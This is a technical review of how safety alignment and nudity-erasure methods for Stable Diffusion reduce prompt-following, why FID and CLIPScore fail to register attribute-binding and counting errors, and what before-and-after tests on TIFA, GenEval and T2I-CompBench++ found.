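# High benchmark scores and lost prompt-following in aligned generative models

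## What alignment changes in an image model and how the loss is usually measured

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt. Most research on making such models safe uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released model trained on billions of captioned web images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion's makers left sexual and violent material in the training data, and that the model can produce such images even when the prompt does not mention them. Researchers have therefore developed ways to alter the trained model so that it stops producing these images.

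The alterations can also affect harmless requests. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for vases in a stated number and stated colours. The safety-altered model gets the vases wrong, yet its image scores higher than the unaltered model's on CLIPScore, a standard automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt.

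Another prompt from the same paper, "A small blue book sitting on a large red book", contains several constraints, or requirements that can be checked one at a time: there must be two books, one small and one large, one blue and one red, and the small blue one must lie on top. An image of a large blue book on a small red one fails at attribute binding, which means putting each attribute on the object it was requested for and on no other. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "a green banana and a brown dog" because it has nothing to do with nudity. Several models that had been altered to remove nudity left out one of the two objects or let the colour of one leak onto the other.

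The base model is the model before the alteration under study. Alignment is any later training or editing meant to make a model safer or closer to what people want. Concept erasure, also called unlearning, is the kind of alignment that edits an image model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Researchers edit models because retraining them takes a lot of computing time. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts retraining Stable Diffusion at more than 150,000 GPU hours. It also notes that Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produces explicit images and draws ordinary content less well than earlier versions.

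### Three places to intervene

In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be close together for prompts with similar meanings. A denoising network (a U-Net) then makes the picture, starting from random noise. It predicts what part of the current image is noise, subtracts a little of it, and repeats this for around fifty steps. At every step, its cross-attention layers use the embeddings to link words to regions of the image.

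The network actually makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $c_p$ is the embedded prompt, and $s_g$ sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. A safety method can change the encoder, change the network, or leave both unchanged and alter this sum during generation.

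DES changes the encoder. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, retrain it so that unsafe prompts receive the embeddings of safe ones. For each unsafe prompt they pick the least similar safe prompt in their training set, subtract the direction that stands for "nudity", and use the result as the target. The training objective is a weighted sum:

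$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + (1-\lambda)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{nudity}})$$

The unsafe term moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards their targets, and the nudity term moves the embedding of the word "nudity" towards that of an empty prompt. The safe term keeps the embeddings of harmless prompts near their original positions. Ahn and Jung include it because the encoder uses the same parameters for both kinds of prompt, so changing the embeddings of one kind tends to change those of the other. Training uses 6,911 pairs of prompts with $\lambda$ set to 0.3, and takes 90 seconds.

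MACE, by Lu and colleagues, changes the network in two steps. It first rewrites weights in the cross-attention layers so that the words around an erased phrase no longer carry information about it, then trains a small add-on for each concept that suppresses the network's attention to the phrase itself. The rewriting step also includes a term that penalizes changes to the effect of a set of other words. By default, these words come from COCO, Microsoft's large collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions.

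SLD, short for safe latent diffusion, changes neither part. Schramowski and colleagues have the network make a third prediction at each step, based on a written list of unwanted things ("hate, harassment, violence" and so on), and steer the image away from it:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma\big]$$

The correction $\gamma$ applies only where the image is heading towards the unwanted list, as judged by a set threshold, and is zero elsewhere. In three of the four recommended settings, it also stays at zero for the first 7 to 15 steps, when the broad layout takes shape, so the steering alters details and mostly leaves the composition alone. The strongest setting has no delay.

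So all three methods include protection for harmless prompts, because their designers expected some damage to them. Whether that protection appears to work depends on what one measures.

### Scores for safety and scores for everything else

The usual safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of unsafe or adversarial prompts that still yield an unsafe image. A lower rate means a safer model. An automatic detector generally classifies the images, and for nudity this is often NudeNet. Komaei Koma and colleagues point out that this measure is not enough by itself, because a model that returned a black square for every prompt would get a perfect score. Evaluations therefore also measure utility, which is how well the model still serves harmless requests.

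Safety papers mostly report utility as coarse scores, each a single number for overall image quality or overall match to the prompt. The two most common are the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and CLIPScore. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to rate how similar an image is to its prompt, so higher is better. Researchers almost always generate images from a large set of COCO captions, often 10,000 or 30,000, compute both scores, and compare them with the base model's.

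There is less agreement on how large a change should count as a loss. Lu and colleagues observed that editing a model moves FID and CLIPScore in no consistent direction, and concluded that performance is "acceptable as long as FID and CLIP score remain within a reasonable range". They give no figures for this range. They also took both the words their method is meant to protect and their test captions from COCO, so the test uses harmless prompts much like those the method was set up to protect.

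A structured test instead splits the prompt into its requirements and checks each one separately. Most of the evidence on image models comes from three such tests.

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to list the elements of each prompt and write two questions about each one. For "A photo of three dogs", the element "three" gives "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". A second model answers the questions from the image, and the image's score is the share of answers that are correct. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions in twelve categories. Yousaf and colleagues, who rely on it heavily, replaced the original answering models with a newer one, Qwen-3-32B.

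GenEval is a small benchmark of 553 prompts. The prompts follow a fixed format and describe simple scenes, such as one object, two objects, a given number of objects, an object in a given colour, one object in a given position relative to another, or two objects each in its own colour. An object-detection model checks whether the right objects are present in the right number and place, and a CLIP-based classifier checks their colours.

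T2I-CompBench++ has eight categories: colour, shape, texture, 2D position, 3D position, number, non-spatial relations, and prompts that combine several of these. The scoring method depends on the category. A question-answering model scores colour, shape and texture, and an object detector scores position and number. The non-spatial category relies on CLIP similarity, so that part of the test is close to a coarse score.

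TIFA's average score has a related weakness when quoted alone. About 44% of its questions concern objects, people and animals, against roughly 7% for colour and 4% for counting. A model could get much worse at counting and lose only a few points overall, which is why the category figures matter. TIFA takes 2,000 of its prompts from COCO captions, the same kind of text that safety researchers use to compute FID and CLIPScore. For those prompts, the coarse and structured approaches differ only in what they check after the images are generated.

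### What twelve safety methods reported

Yousaf and colleagues tabulated how the developers of twelve safety methods had measured utility. Ten reported both FID and CLIPScore, SalUn's developers reported FID but not CLIPScore, and SafeR-CLIP's reported CLIPScore but not FID. SafeR-CLIP is an earlier method by Yousaf and several of the same co-authors, so the criticism covers their own past practice. Nine of the twelve used COCO, and seven of those used nothing else: DES, AdvUnlearn, ESD, RECE, RACE, MACE and AlignGuard. Safe-CLIP added a second collection of web images, and SLD added a study with human judges. SalUn's developers instead used the classes they had not erased, and SafeR-CLIP's used a set of varied test prompts. The entry for STEREO is "I2P Unsafe Prompts", an odd choice for measuring damage to harmless requests.

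The table has columns only for the two coarse scores, so it cannot show that nobody ran a structured test. Yousaf and colleagues also chose which twelve to include, and they have a competing method. But the papers themselves fit the pattern. Ahn and Jung's abstract bases its claim of preserved image quality on FID and CLIPScore. Among newer work, *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) evaluates harmless output with CLIPScore and with LPIPS, which measures how different the aligned model's picture looks from the original model's.

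Some developers tested more than the table shows. When erasing one class of object, such as airplanes, Lu and colleagues generated 200 images of each of nine other classes and used CLIP to check that the right object appeared. This check is more specific than FID, but the prompts were all "a photo of the" followed by one noun, so they could not test whether the model produced the right number of objects or gave each attribute to the right object. In the SLD study, human judges compared images from the steered and unsteered models and said whether the steered one was at least as good in quality and in fit to the text. The judges could notice a missing vase, but they gave one verdict per comparison, which does not record which constraint failed.

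Yousaf and colleagues call the resulting gap "the illusion of high utility", claiming both that alignment made these models worse at satisfying constraints and that the usual scores did not show it. Either claim could be true without the other. A model's CLIPScore could fall along with its ability to count, or its scores could hold steady because little had gone wrong. Testing the first claim requires running the same structured test on the same model before and after alignment. Testing the second requires the coarse scores of those same models and some standard for how large a drop should concern a reader, which a "reasonable range" without figures does not provide. Most of the direct evidence for both claims comes from safety-aligned image models, especially Stable Diffusion 1.4 after the removal of nudity, and the evidence is weaker for other kinds of model and alignment.

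## What FID and CLIPScore compute, and which errors they cannot register

FID and CLIPScore are fixed formulas, so we can work out on paper which mistakes change their values. Of the two, only CLIPScore takes the prompt into account.

### FID compares two sets of images

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to judge an earlier kind of image generator, the generative adversarial network. To compute it, a researcher runs every generated image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps the values from its last pooling layer. These values, called features, describe the image as a list of numbers. The researcher does the same with a set of real images and compares the two sets:

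$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $m$ is the average feature list of the generated images and $m_w$ that of the real ones. $C$ and $C_w$ are the covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies from image to image and which features rise and fall together. $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to $(m-m_w)^2 + (\sigma-\sigma_w)^2$, where $\sigma$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations. FID is therefore zero when both sets have the same average and the same spread, and it grows as the averages or spreads move further apart.

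Two quite different sets of images can have the same average and spread. Heusel and colleagues knew that a full comparison would need many more statistics, but used only these two "for practical reasons".

The paper that introduced FID tested it on photographs of celebrities' faces, which were damaged by adding noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, or by mixing in unrelated pictures. FID rose steadily as each kind of damage got worse. This is good evidence that FID measures how far a set of images departs from a set of real ones, but the photographs had no prompts, so the test doesn't show whether FID detects images that fail to match their prompts.

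The formula has no place for a prompt either. Suppose a model has produced one image for each of 10,000 captions, and write $\phi(x_i)$ for the features of image $i$. Then

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i), \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\phi(x_i)-m\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-m\big)^{\top}$$

If we shuffle the images so that the caption about vases gets a picture of a dog and the caption about a dog gets a picture of a kitchen, both sums contain the same terms in a different order, so $m$, $C$ and FID do not change. A model that gives every prompt an image meant for another prompt would therefore get the same FID as a model that gives the same images to the right prompts.

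No safety method shuffles a model's images like this, but ordinary errors can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the test includes prompts for a blue book on a red one and for a red book on a blue one, and the model reverses the colours both times. The set still contains one image of each arrangement. The same is true if the model draws three vases when asked for two and two when asked for three.

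If a model regularly leaves out the second object in a prompt, the overall set of images changes, and FID can register this if the Inception features respond to it. But the score may improve or worsen. FID measures the distance to real photographs, not to the base model's images, so a change that brings the images' statistics closer to those of the photographs improves FID even if the model follows its prompts less well.

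### CLIPScore and its narrow range

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed their measure for grading captions of existing images. Researchers who test image generators use it the other way round, to grade images made from existing captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a single vector (a list of 512 numbers in ViT-B/32, the version Hessel and colleagues used). The score depends on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

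$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max\big(\cos(c, v),\, 0\big)$$

where $c$ is the caption's vector and $v$ the image's. A cosine can run from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative one, and their values generally lay between about 0 and 0.4. They multiplied by 2.5 to stretch this range to roughly 0 to 1, and noted that the factor suits only ViT-B/32.

Safety papers, however, tend to report CLIPScores near 26, probably because they leave out the factor of 2.5 and multiply the cosine by 100, so 26 means a cosine of 0.26. *Modest-Align* (2025) uses a similar scale, dividing the cosine by CLIP's "temperature", a constant of about 0.01, and reports an average of 30.48 for real COCO photographs with their human-written captions. A score of 26 is not far below that average.

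The typical score of an image paired with the wrong caption is harder to establish. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) reports cosine similarities for synthetic images of roadworks, paired with their own captions and with those of other images. The 300 matched pairs averaged 0.243 and the 22,200 mismatched pairs averaged 0.178. The safety papers multiply cosines by 100, so on their scale the averages are 24.3 and 17.8, a gap of 6.5 points. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of more than 4 points. If both groups are normally distributed, a randomly chosen mismatched pair would outscore a randomly chosen matched pair about one time in seven.

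Those images all cover one narrow subject, so even a wrong caption probably described the picture in part. Mismatched captions should score lower on more varied images. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) found that the average cosine between COCO images and captions was close to zero. The usable range therefore differs a good deal between studies, and a CLIPScore is hard to interpret without a matched and a mismatched value from the same images and version of CLIP.

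If an aligned model draws a vase in the wrong colour, the image still shows a vase, so it should score near the top of the range. In *FINEMATCH* (2024), a collection of images whose captions contain wrong details, the average cosine between image and caption is between 0.30 and 0.35, about as high as for COCO photographs with correct captions. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the images are different, but a wrong detail clearly does not push the score to the bottom of the range.

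### Which errors lower the score

CLIP detects some kinds of caption error better than others. Each test in the table below gives CLIP an image with one correct caption and one or more wrong ones, and counts how often the correct caption gets the highest similarity. Hessel and colleagues ran the first two tests, and Kang, Song and colleagues ran the others in *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025). All figures are for ViT-B/32.

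| What is wrong in the wrong caption | Test | Correct choices | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It describes a different image | Pascal-50S | 99.3% | 50% | Hessel and colleagues |
| One noun | FOIL | 87.2% | 50% | Hessel and colleagues |
| Attributes exchanged between objects | VG-Attribution | 61.3% | 50% | Kang and colleagues |
| Attributes of simple coloured shapes | CLEVR-bind | 22.2% | 25% | Kang and colleagues |
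| Position of one object relative to another | WhatsUp | 31.9% | 25% | Kang and colleagues |
| Position of objects in COCO photographs | COCO-QA | 47.0% | 50% | Kang and colleagues |

The tests use different images, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. CLIP is nearly always right when the wrong caption belongs to another picture, and usually right when it swaps one object for another, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". When the wrong caption names the correct objects but mixes up their attributes or positions, CLIP does little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. For example, it gives the prompt "a purple sphere" a very high similarity to a picture of a purple cube and a yellow sphere.

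VG-Attribution comes from a benchmark that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in 2022. They concluded that models like CLIP often behave as though a caption were a bag of words, responding to which words are present but very little to how they fit together.

In a safety evaluation, an aligned model that leaves the dog out of "a green banana and a brown dog" should get a lower CLIPScore because an object is missing. But a model that draws a brown banana and a green dog may score almost as well as one that gets the colors right.

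### Why CLIP can learn to ignore word order

CLIP's weakness with attributes follows naturally from its training. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and captions from the web, in large batches. For each image $X_i$ in a batch, the encoders compute its similarity $s$ to its own caption $T_i$ and to every other caption in the batch. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) sets out, the objective rests on this fraction:

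$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big(s(X_i, T_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp\big(s(X_i, T_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $\tau$ is the temperature. Training pushes the fraction towards 1 by making the image's similarity to its own caption much higher than its similarity to any other caption. A second fraction does the same for each caption against all the images.

If a training photograph has the caption "a green banana and a brown dog", CLIP must distinguish that caption from the others in its batch. The original batches held 32,768 pairs, and almost none of the other 32,767 captions will mention both a banana and a dog. An encoder that only detects the words "green", "banana", "brown" and "dog" can therefore give the correct caption a probability very close to 1. It would need to represent which colour belongs to which object only if the batch also contained "a brown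 banana and a green dog". An encoder that ignored word order would then give both captions the same similarity to the photograph, so the probability of the correct one could not rise above one half.

Such pairs of captions rarely appear in the same training batch. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, give this as one reason why CLIP also confuses "a dog on the grass" with "a dog not on the grass". Ignoring sentence structure raises the training loss very little, so training does little to correct it.

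If that explanation is right, adding the missing pairs to the training data should help, and to some extent it does. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on deliberately confusable captions, scored 72.4% on VG-Attribution in Kang and colleagues' comparison. But the wrong captions in that test are much like the ones in NegCLIP's training, and on the coloured shapes of CLEVR-bind it scored 21.8%, no better than the original CLIP.

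Changing the training objective did not help either. SigLIP, an encoder from 2023, replaces the fraction above with a separate yes-or-no classification of each pair. It scored 48.4% on VG-Attribution and 13.3% on CLEVR-bind, both below chance. CoCa, which is also trained to write captions, scored 50.8% and 19.2%. These encoders all date from 2023 or earlier, and later ones may do better, but the results show that a newer encoder is not necessarily better at measuring whether an image satisfies its prompt.

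### Can any shared embedding space do better?

Kang and colleagues argue that the problem goes deeper than training data. They consider any system that, like CLIP, gives every image and every text one vector of length 1 and compares them by cosine. They then ask whether an ideal encoder, free to put each vector wherever it liked, could meet four conditions:

- **Content.** An image of a car must be closer to the word "car" than to the word "ball", and a red car must be closer to a black car than to a different kind of object.
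- **Attribute binding.** An image of a red car must be closer to the word "red" than an image of a black car is, and an image of a red car with a black ball must not have the same vector as one of a black car with a red ball.
- **Position.** Moving an object, or changing its position relative to another, must change the image's vector, and images that share an arrangement must be closer than images that do not.
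- **Negation.** "Not a chair" must be further from a picture of a chair than other texts are. It must also be closer to "not a penguin" than "chair" is to "penguin", because a great many pictures contain neither a chair nor a penguin.

According to the paper's abstract, no such space can meet any two of these conditions at once. The proofs show only that a space meeting the content condition cannot also meet any of the other three.

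The conflict between content and attribute binding takes three steps. Write $\mathbf{i}(\cdot)$ for the vector of an image and $\mathbf{t}(\cdot)$ for the vector of a text. An image of a car and a ball should be as close as possible to $\mathbf{i}(\text{car})$ and $\mathbf{i}(\text{ball})$, and as far as possible from the vectors of all other objects. If the object vectors point evenly in all directions, they add up to roughly zero, and the best place for the combined image is halfway between its two objects:

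$$\mathbf{i}(\text{car, ball}) \propto \mathbf{i}(\text{car}) + \mathbf{i}(\text{ball})$$

The next step adds a colour. A red car must stay close to other cars, so redness can shift its vector only slightly. It must also be closer to the word "red" than other cars are, so the shift should go in the direction of that word:

$$\mathbf{i}(\text{red car}) = (1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(\text{car}) + p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red})$$

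Here $\delta$ is a small number, and $p$ depends only on how strongly the object is associated with red. Cars and balls are both often red and often other colors, so Kang and colleagues assume $p$ is the same for both. They treat black the same way, with its own constant $q$.

Putting the two steps together gives the vector for a red car with a black ball:

$$\mathbf{i}(\text{red car, black ball}) \propto (1-\delta)\big[\mathbf{i}(\text{car}) + \mathbf{i}(\text{ball})\big] + p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red}) + q\,\mathbf{t}(\text{black})$$

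An image of a black car with a red ball has the same four terms with the same weights, so the two images have the same vector, which violates the attribute-binding condition. CLIPScore depends on an image only through its vector, so the two images would get the same score on any given prompt.

With a real encoder, the two vectors will differ slightly. But if the colours contribute almost nothing to that difference, lighting, background or style can decide which image scores higher. This may be why CLIPScore was higher for the wrong image in the examples from Yousaf and colleagues, including one where the aligned model failed to draw a yellow beak.

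### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes a simplified world with no more kinds of object than vector dimensions, no overlap between kinds, and one representative image for each. Kang and colleagues reason that if an ideal space is impossible here, it is also impossible in the larger and messier real world.

The assumption that object vectors cancel out does not hold for CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* found that COCO images have an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 with one another, so their vectors are concentrated in one part of the space. The argument still holds, because without the cancellation the combined vector gains an extra term for the sum of all objects, and that term is the same whichever of the two objects is red.

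A more serious problem is that the conditions only require some similarities to be larger than others, whereas the proof derives the single best position for each vector. A space could move the two images very slightly apart, each in its own direction, and still satisfy the inequalities for both content and attribute binding. When Kang and colleagues added random noise to the vectors, the two images still had a cosine of about 1. But this makes them only nearly identical, and a trained encoder could learn shifts that are not random. The result is therefore better read as evidence that a space organised mainly by objects leaves little room for attribute binding, rather than none. This makes little practical difference for CLIPScore, because its scores vary by several points anyway, which can easily hide a tiny gap between two images.

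An earlier proof, in Brody's *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023), depends on much stricter requirements. An image's embedding must have a cosine of exactly 1 with the embedding of every true description and exactly −1 with that of every false one. Suppose one picture shows a cat and another shows a dog. "A cat or a dog" is true of both, so the two pictures' embeddings must point in the same direction. "A cat" is true of the first picture and false of the second, so its embedding must point both in that direction and in the opposite one, which is impossible. CLIP's cosines for correct captions are far below 1, and Brody left open what happens if true descriptions only need a cosine close to 1. Kang and colleagues' conditions are more informative about CLIPScore because they compare similarities instead of fixing their values.

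### Does the proposed repair escape the problem?

Kang and colleagues use the vectors that CLIP's encoders produce for every word or word fragment of the caption and every small patch of the image, instead of reducing the caption and the image to one vector each. They compare every text vector with every image vector, which gives a grid of up to 30 by 197 cosines, and train a small network to judge from the grid whether the caption fits. Words such as "above" and "left of" don't correspond to any particular patch, so each gets a fixed row of numbers in place of its cosines.

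The repaired scorer escapes the proof, which applies only to systems with one vector per image and one per text. It also improves substantially on some tests over the version of CLIP it builds on, from 30.5% to 63.7% on WhatsUp and from 20.2% to 39.9% on CLEVR-bind. As a check, Kang and colleagues trained another small network on CLIP's final vectors alone, and it stayed close to chance on the position tests. This fits their view that the final vectors have already lost the information.

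Still, 39.9% is a modest result when guessing gives 25%. On longer captions with two objects exchanged, the scorer trained on artificial images got 59.8%, slightly below plain CLIP's 60.2%. A later version that used a language model to simplify the captions reached 63.8%. The repair also reduced CLIP's accuracy at recognising flowers, from 67.7% to 43.7% for the scorer trained on COCO. It does not correct the CLIPScores that safety papers have already published, which use the original single vectors.

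Work on negation suggests that single vectors may be less limited than the proof implies. Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 captions, had a language model write a negated version of each, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the originals from the negated versions using the inner layers of CLIP's text encoder. At the fourth layer it was right at least 99% of the time. This alone proves little, since the classifier could have succeeded by detecting words like "no", regardless of what they applied to. But when they shifted the encoder's inner values in the direction the classifier had found, the share of searches whose top image was correct rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. The encoder still produced one vector per caption, so some of the failure came from how CLIP used its vectors and not from a limit on what they could hold.

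For base and aligned models alike, FID ignores which image goes with which prompt, and CLIPScore is poor at checking colours. An aligned model could therefore get much worse at binding colours to objects without either score changing much, but the formulas give no reason to expect that it will.

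## Before-and-after experiments on safety-aligned image models

In 2026, two teams ran structured tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after safety methods altered it. Yousaf and colleagues tested eight existing methods, and Komaei Koma and colleagues tested seventeen variants of sixteen methods developed by others.

### Eight methods on TIFA

Yousaf and colleagues used the publicly released version of each altered model and generated all images with 50 denoising steps, the same guidance strength and the same random seed. Each model generated one image per TIFA prompt, and the Qwen model then answered the questions about the images. About two thirds are yes-or-no questions, and the rest are multiple choice.

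Four of the eight methods retrain the text encoder: DES, AdvUnlearn, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP. AdvUnlearn trains it against adversarial prompts, while Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP move the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards those of safe ones. MACE, RECE and STEREO change the denoising network, and SLD changes neither. The last column of the table gives the category with the largest loss, excluding shape for a reason explained below.

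| Model | TIFA score | Loss in points | Loss in per cent | Worst category, loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.3 | | | |
| RECE | 74.8 | 1.5 | 2.0% | Food, 3.9 |
| SLD | 73.9 | 2.4 | 3.1% | Activities, 5.0 |
| DES | 71.6 | 4.7 | 6.2% | Food, 13.0 |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 6.4 | 8.4% | Activities, 9.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 13.2 | 17.3% | Counting, 19.1 |
| MACE | 62.6 | 13.7 | 18.0% | Food, 29.2 |
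| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 15.6 | 20.4% | Food, 25.6 |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 16.2 | 21.2% | Food, 26.0 |

All eight altered models scored below the base model. Where a method intervenes does not predict the size of the loss, since both the encoder methods and the network methods include mild and severe cases.

The paper reports that DES lost 6.2% overall and 13.0% on food, but the first figure is relative to the base model's score and the second is a drop in points, from 84.1 to 71.1. Measured both ways, DES lost 4.7 points (6.2%) overall and 13.0 points (15.5%) on food.

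DES lost 9.1 points on materials and 5.7 on objects, but only 4.3 on counting and 1.2 on spatial relations. This is a little surprising, because the paper's examples of vases and books involve counts, colours and sizes. AdvUnlearn's results fit those examples better. Its counting score fell from 63.6 to 44.5, and its colour score from 79.9 to 64.6.

Using one image per prompt and a single seed adds little noise to the overall average, because random variation between images mostly cancels out over 4,081 prompts. The standard error of a model's average would be about 0.3 points if every question were independent, and about 0.7 if each image passed or failed all its questions together. DES's loss of 4.7 points is far too large to be chance on either assumption. RECE's loss of 1.5 points is less certain, and the paper gives no error bars.

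Scores for single categories are noisier. RECE's shape score rose by 8.7 points, from 58.0 to 66.7. The gaps between all the models' shape scores suggest that the category has at most 140 questions, in which case the rise would reflect a dozen answers or fewer.

### The same methods on other tests

Yousaf and colleagues also ran GenEval on all eight methods and T2I-CompBench++ on seven of them. For three methods, they added 100 prompts from DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long, detailed descriptions. These prompts average 66 words, and GPT-4o judged the images. The table gives each method's loss relative to the base model. The T2I-CompBench++ column averages the eight category scores in the paper.

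| Method | TIFA | GenEval | T2I-CompBench++ | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 2% | 8% | 7% | |
| SLD | 3% | 4% | 6% | |
| DES | 6% | 7% | 5% | 21% |
| STEREO | 8% | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| AdvUnlearn | 17% | 11% | 38% | 39% |
| MACE | 18% | 41% | 35% | |
| SafeR-CLIP | 20% | 35% | 24% | |
| Safe-CLIP | 21% | 36% | | |

Every figure is a loss, so the finding does not depend on TIFA. The size of the loss and the ranking of the methods vary by test. STEREO did better than AdvUnlearn on TIFA but clearly worse on GenEval.

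On GenEval, the base model drew a single requested object correctly 98.1% of the time, and DES, RECE, AdvUnlearn and SLD stayed within two points of that. These four methods lost more accuracy when the prompt named two objects. The base model scored 34.9%, DES 30.1%, RECE 27.5%, SLD 25.8% and AdvUnlearn 20.5%, while MACE scored 8.8%. Counting accuracy fell below the base model's 36.9% for every method except SLD, which scored 40.0%.

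These GenEval averages cover only four of the benchmark's six categories. Yousaf and colleagues left out position and attribute binding because the base model almost always fails them. This was reasonable, but it means their GenEval results don't measure whether alignment makes a model put colours on the wrong objects.

On DPG-Bench, the base model scored 56.1, STEREO 44.7, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES scored 21% lower than the base model on these long prompts, compared with 6% lower on TIFA. Long prompts contain more constraints, which give the model more chances to fail, and this may explain the difference. But the DPG-Bench test also used a different judge and only 100 prompts, so it is weak evidence about the effect of prompt length.

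### Seventeen variants of concept erasure

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, all used to remove nudity. They ran seventeen variants on T2I-CompBench++ and twelve on GenEval, excluding prompts that mentioned nudity. They also measured how well each variant erased nudity, using 200 prompts from I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The base model scored 0% on this test.

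The table lists the variants by their average change on T2I-CompBench++. A minus sign means the altered model did worse than the base model.

| Method | Nudity erased | T2I-CompBench++ average | GenEval average | GenEval, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −4.1% | −23.7% |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | +0.9% | −7.9% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | +1.5% | −2.2% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | | |
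| FMN | 32.0% | −3.5% | −5.4% | −22.3% |
| RECE | 97.5% | −5.1% | | |
| ResAlign-s | 100% | −5.7% | | |
| Receler | 95.0% | −6.7% | −4.3% | −26.6% |
| EAP | 93.0% | −6.7% | −8.6% | −25.2% |
| SAFREE | 93.0% | −7.8% | | |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −11.1% | −31.7% |
| RACE | 84.5% | −14.9% | | |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −15.9% | −30.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −10.2% | −43.2% |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −70.2% | −89.9% |
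| Scissorhands | 100% | −63.2% | −96.5% | −98.6% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −96.5% | −99.3% |

The failures of the lowest-ranked methods are obvious from a handful of images. SalUn and Scissorhands produced much the same background, such as a brick wall, for different prompts. EraseDiff put a generic figure in the middle of the image whatever position the prompt specified. AdvUnlearn failed more subtly, mostly by ignoring the first object when a prompt named several.

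UCE, SPM and ACE did best, keeping their averages close to the base model's. Komaei Koma and colleagues suggest that this is because more localised edits do less harm. UCE and SPM confine their changes to particular layers, but so does MACE, which lost 17%, so localised editing cannot be the whole explanation.

#### Which abilities suffered most

The published losses on T2I-CompBench++, averaged over methods, are largest for 2D position (41%) and colour (29%), followed by texture (26%) and number (23%). They are smallest for shape (10%) and non-spatial relations (7%). Averaging the seventeen published rows gives slightly smaller losses (about 38% for 2D position, 26% for colour and 6% for non-spatial relations), so the paper's summary row probably leaves out some methods.

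The collapsed models make these average losses much larger. The median method lost 31% on 2D position and 15% on colour, but only 5% on number. The evidence that a typical erasure method damages counting is therefore much weaker than the 23% average loss suggests.

Percentages also make the loss on 2D position look larger than it is compared with the others. Position had the largest percentage loss, but the base model scored only 0.117 on it, and the published average after erasure is 0.069, a fall of 0.048. The largest absolute loss was on colour, which fell by 0.105, from 0.357 to 0.252.

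The small loss on non-spatial relations is not good evidence that methods other than EraseDiff preserved this ability, because T2I-CompBench++ scores the category with CLIP similarity. EraseDiff lost only 36% of its score on non-spatial relations, compared with 97% on colour, even though its pictures had little to do with the prompts.

Shape is the exception, with eleven of the seventeen variants scoring higher than the base model. Removing nudity seems unlikely to make so many models better at drawing shapes. A simpler explanation is that the base model happened to score low in this experiment. It scored 0.326 for shape here and 0.38 in the experiment by Yousaf and colleagues. RECE's shape score was similar in both, at 0.387 and 0.37, but relative to the base model this was an 18.5% gain here and a small loss in the other experiment.

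#### How a structured average can hide a loss

UCE had the best average on T2I-CompBench++, 1.2% above the base model, but that average does not show its losses on specific skills. Its score for 2D position on the same benchmark fell by 21.6%. On GenEval, the share of images with both requested objects fell from 35.1% to 26.8%, a relative loss of 23.7%.

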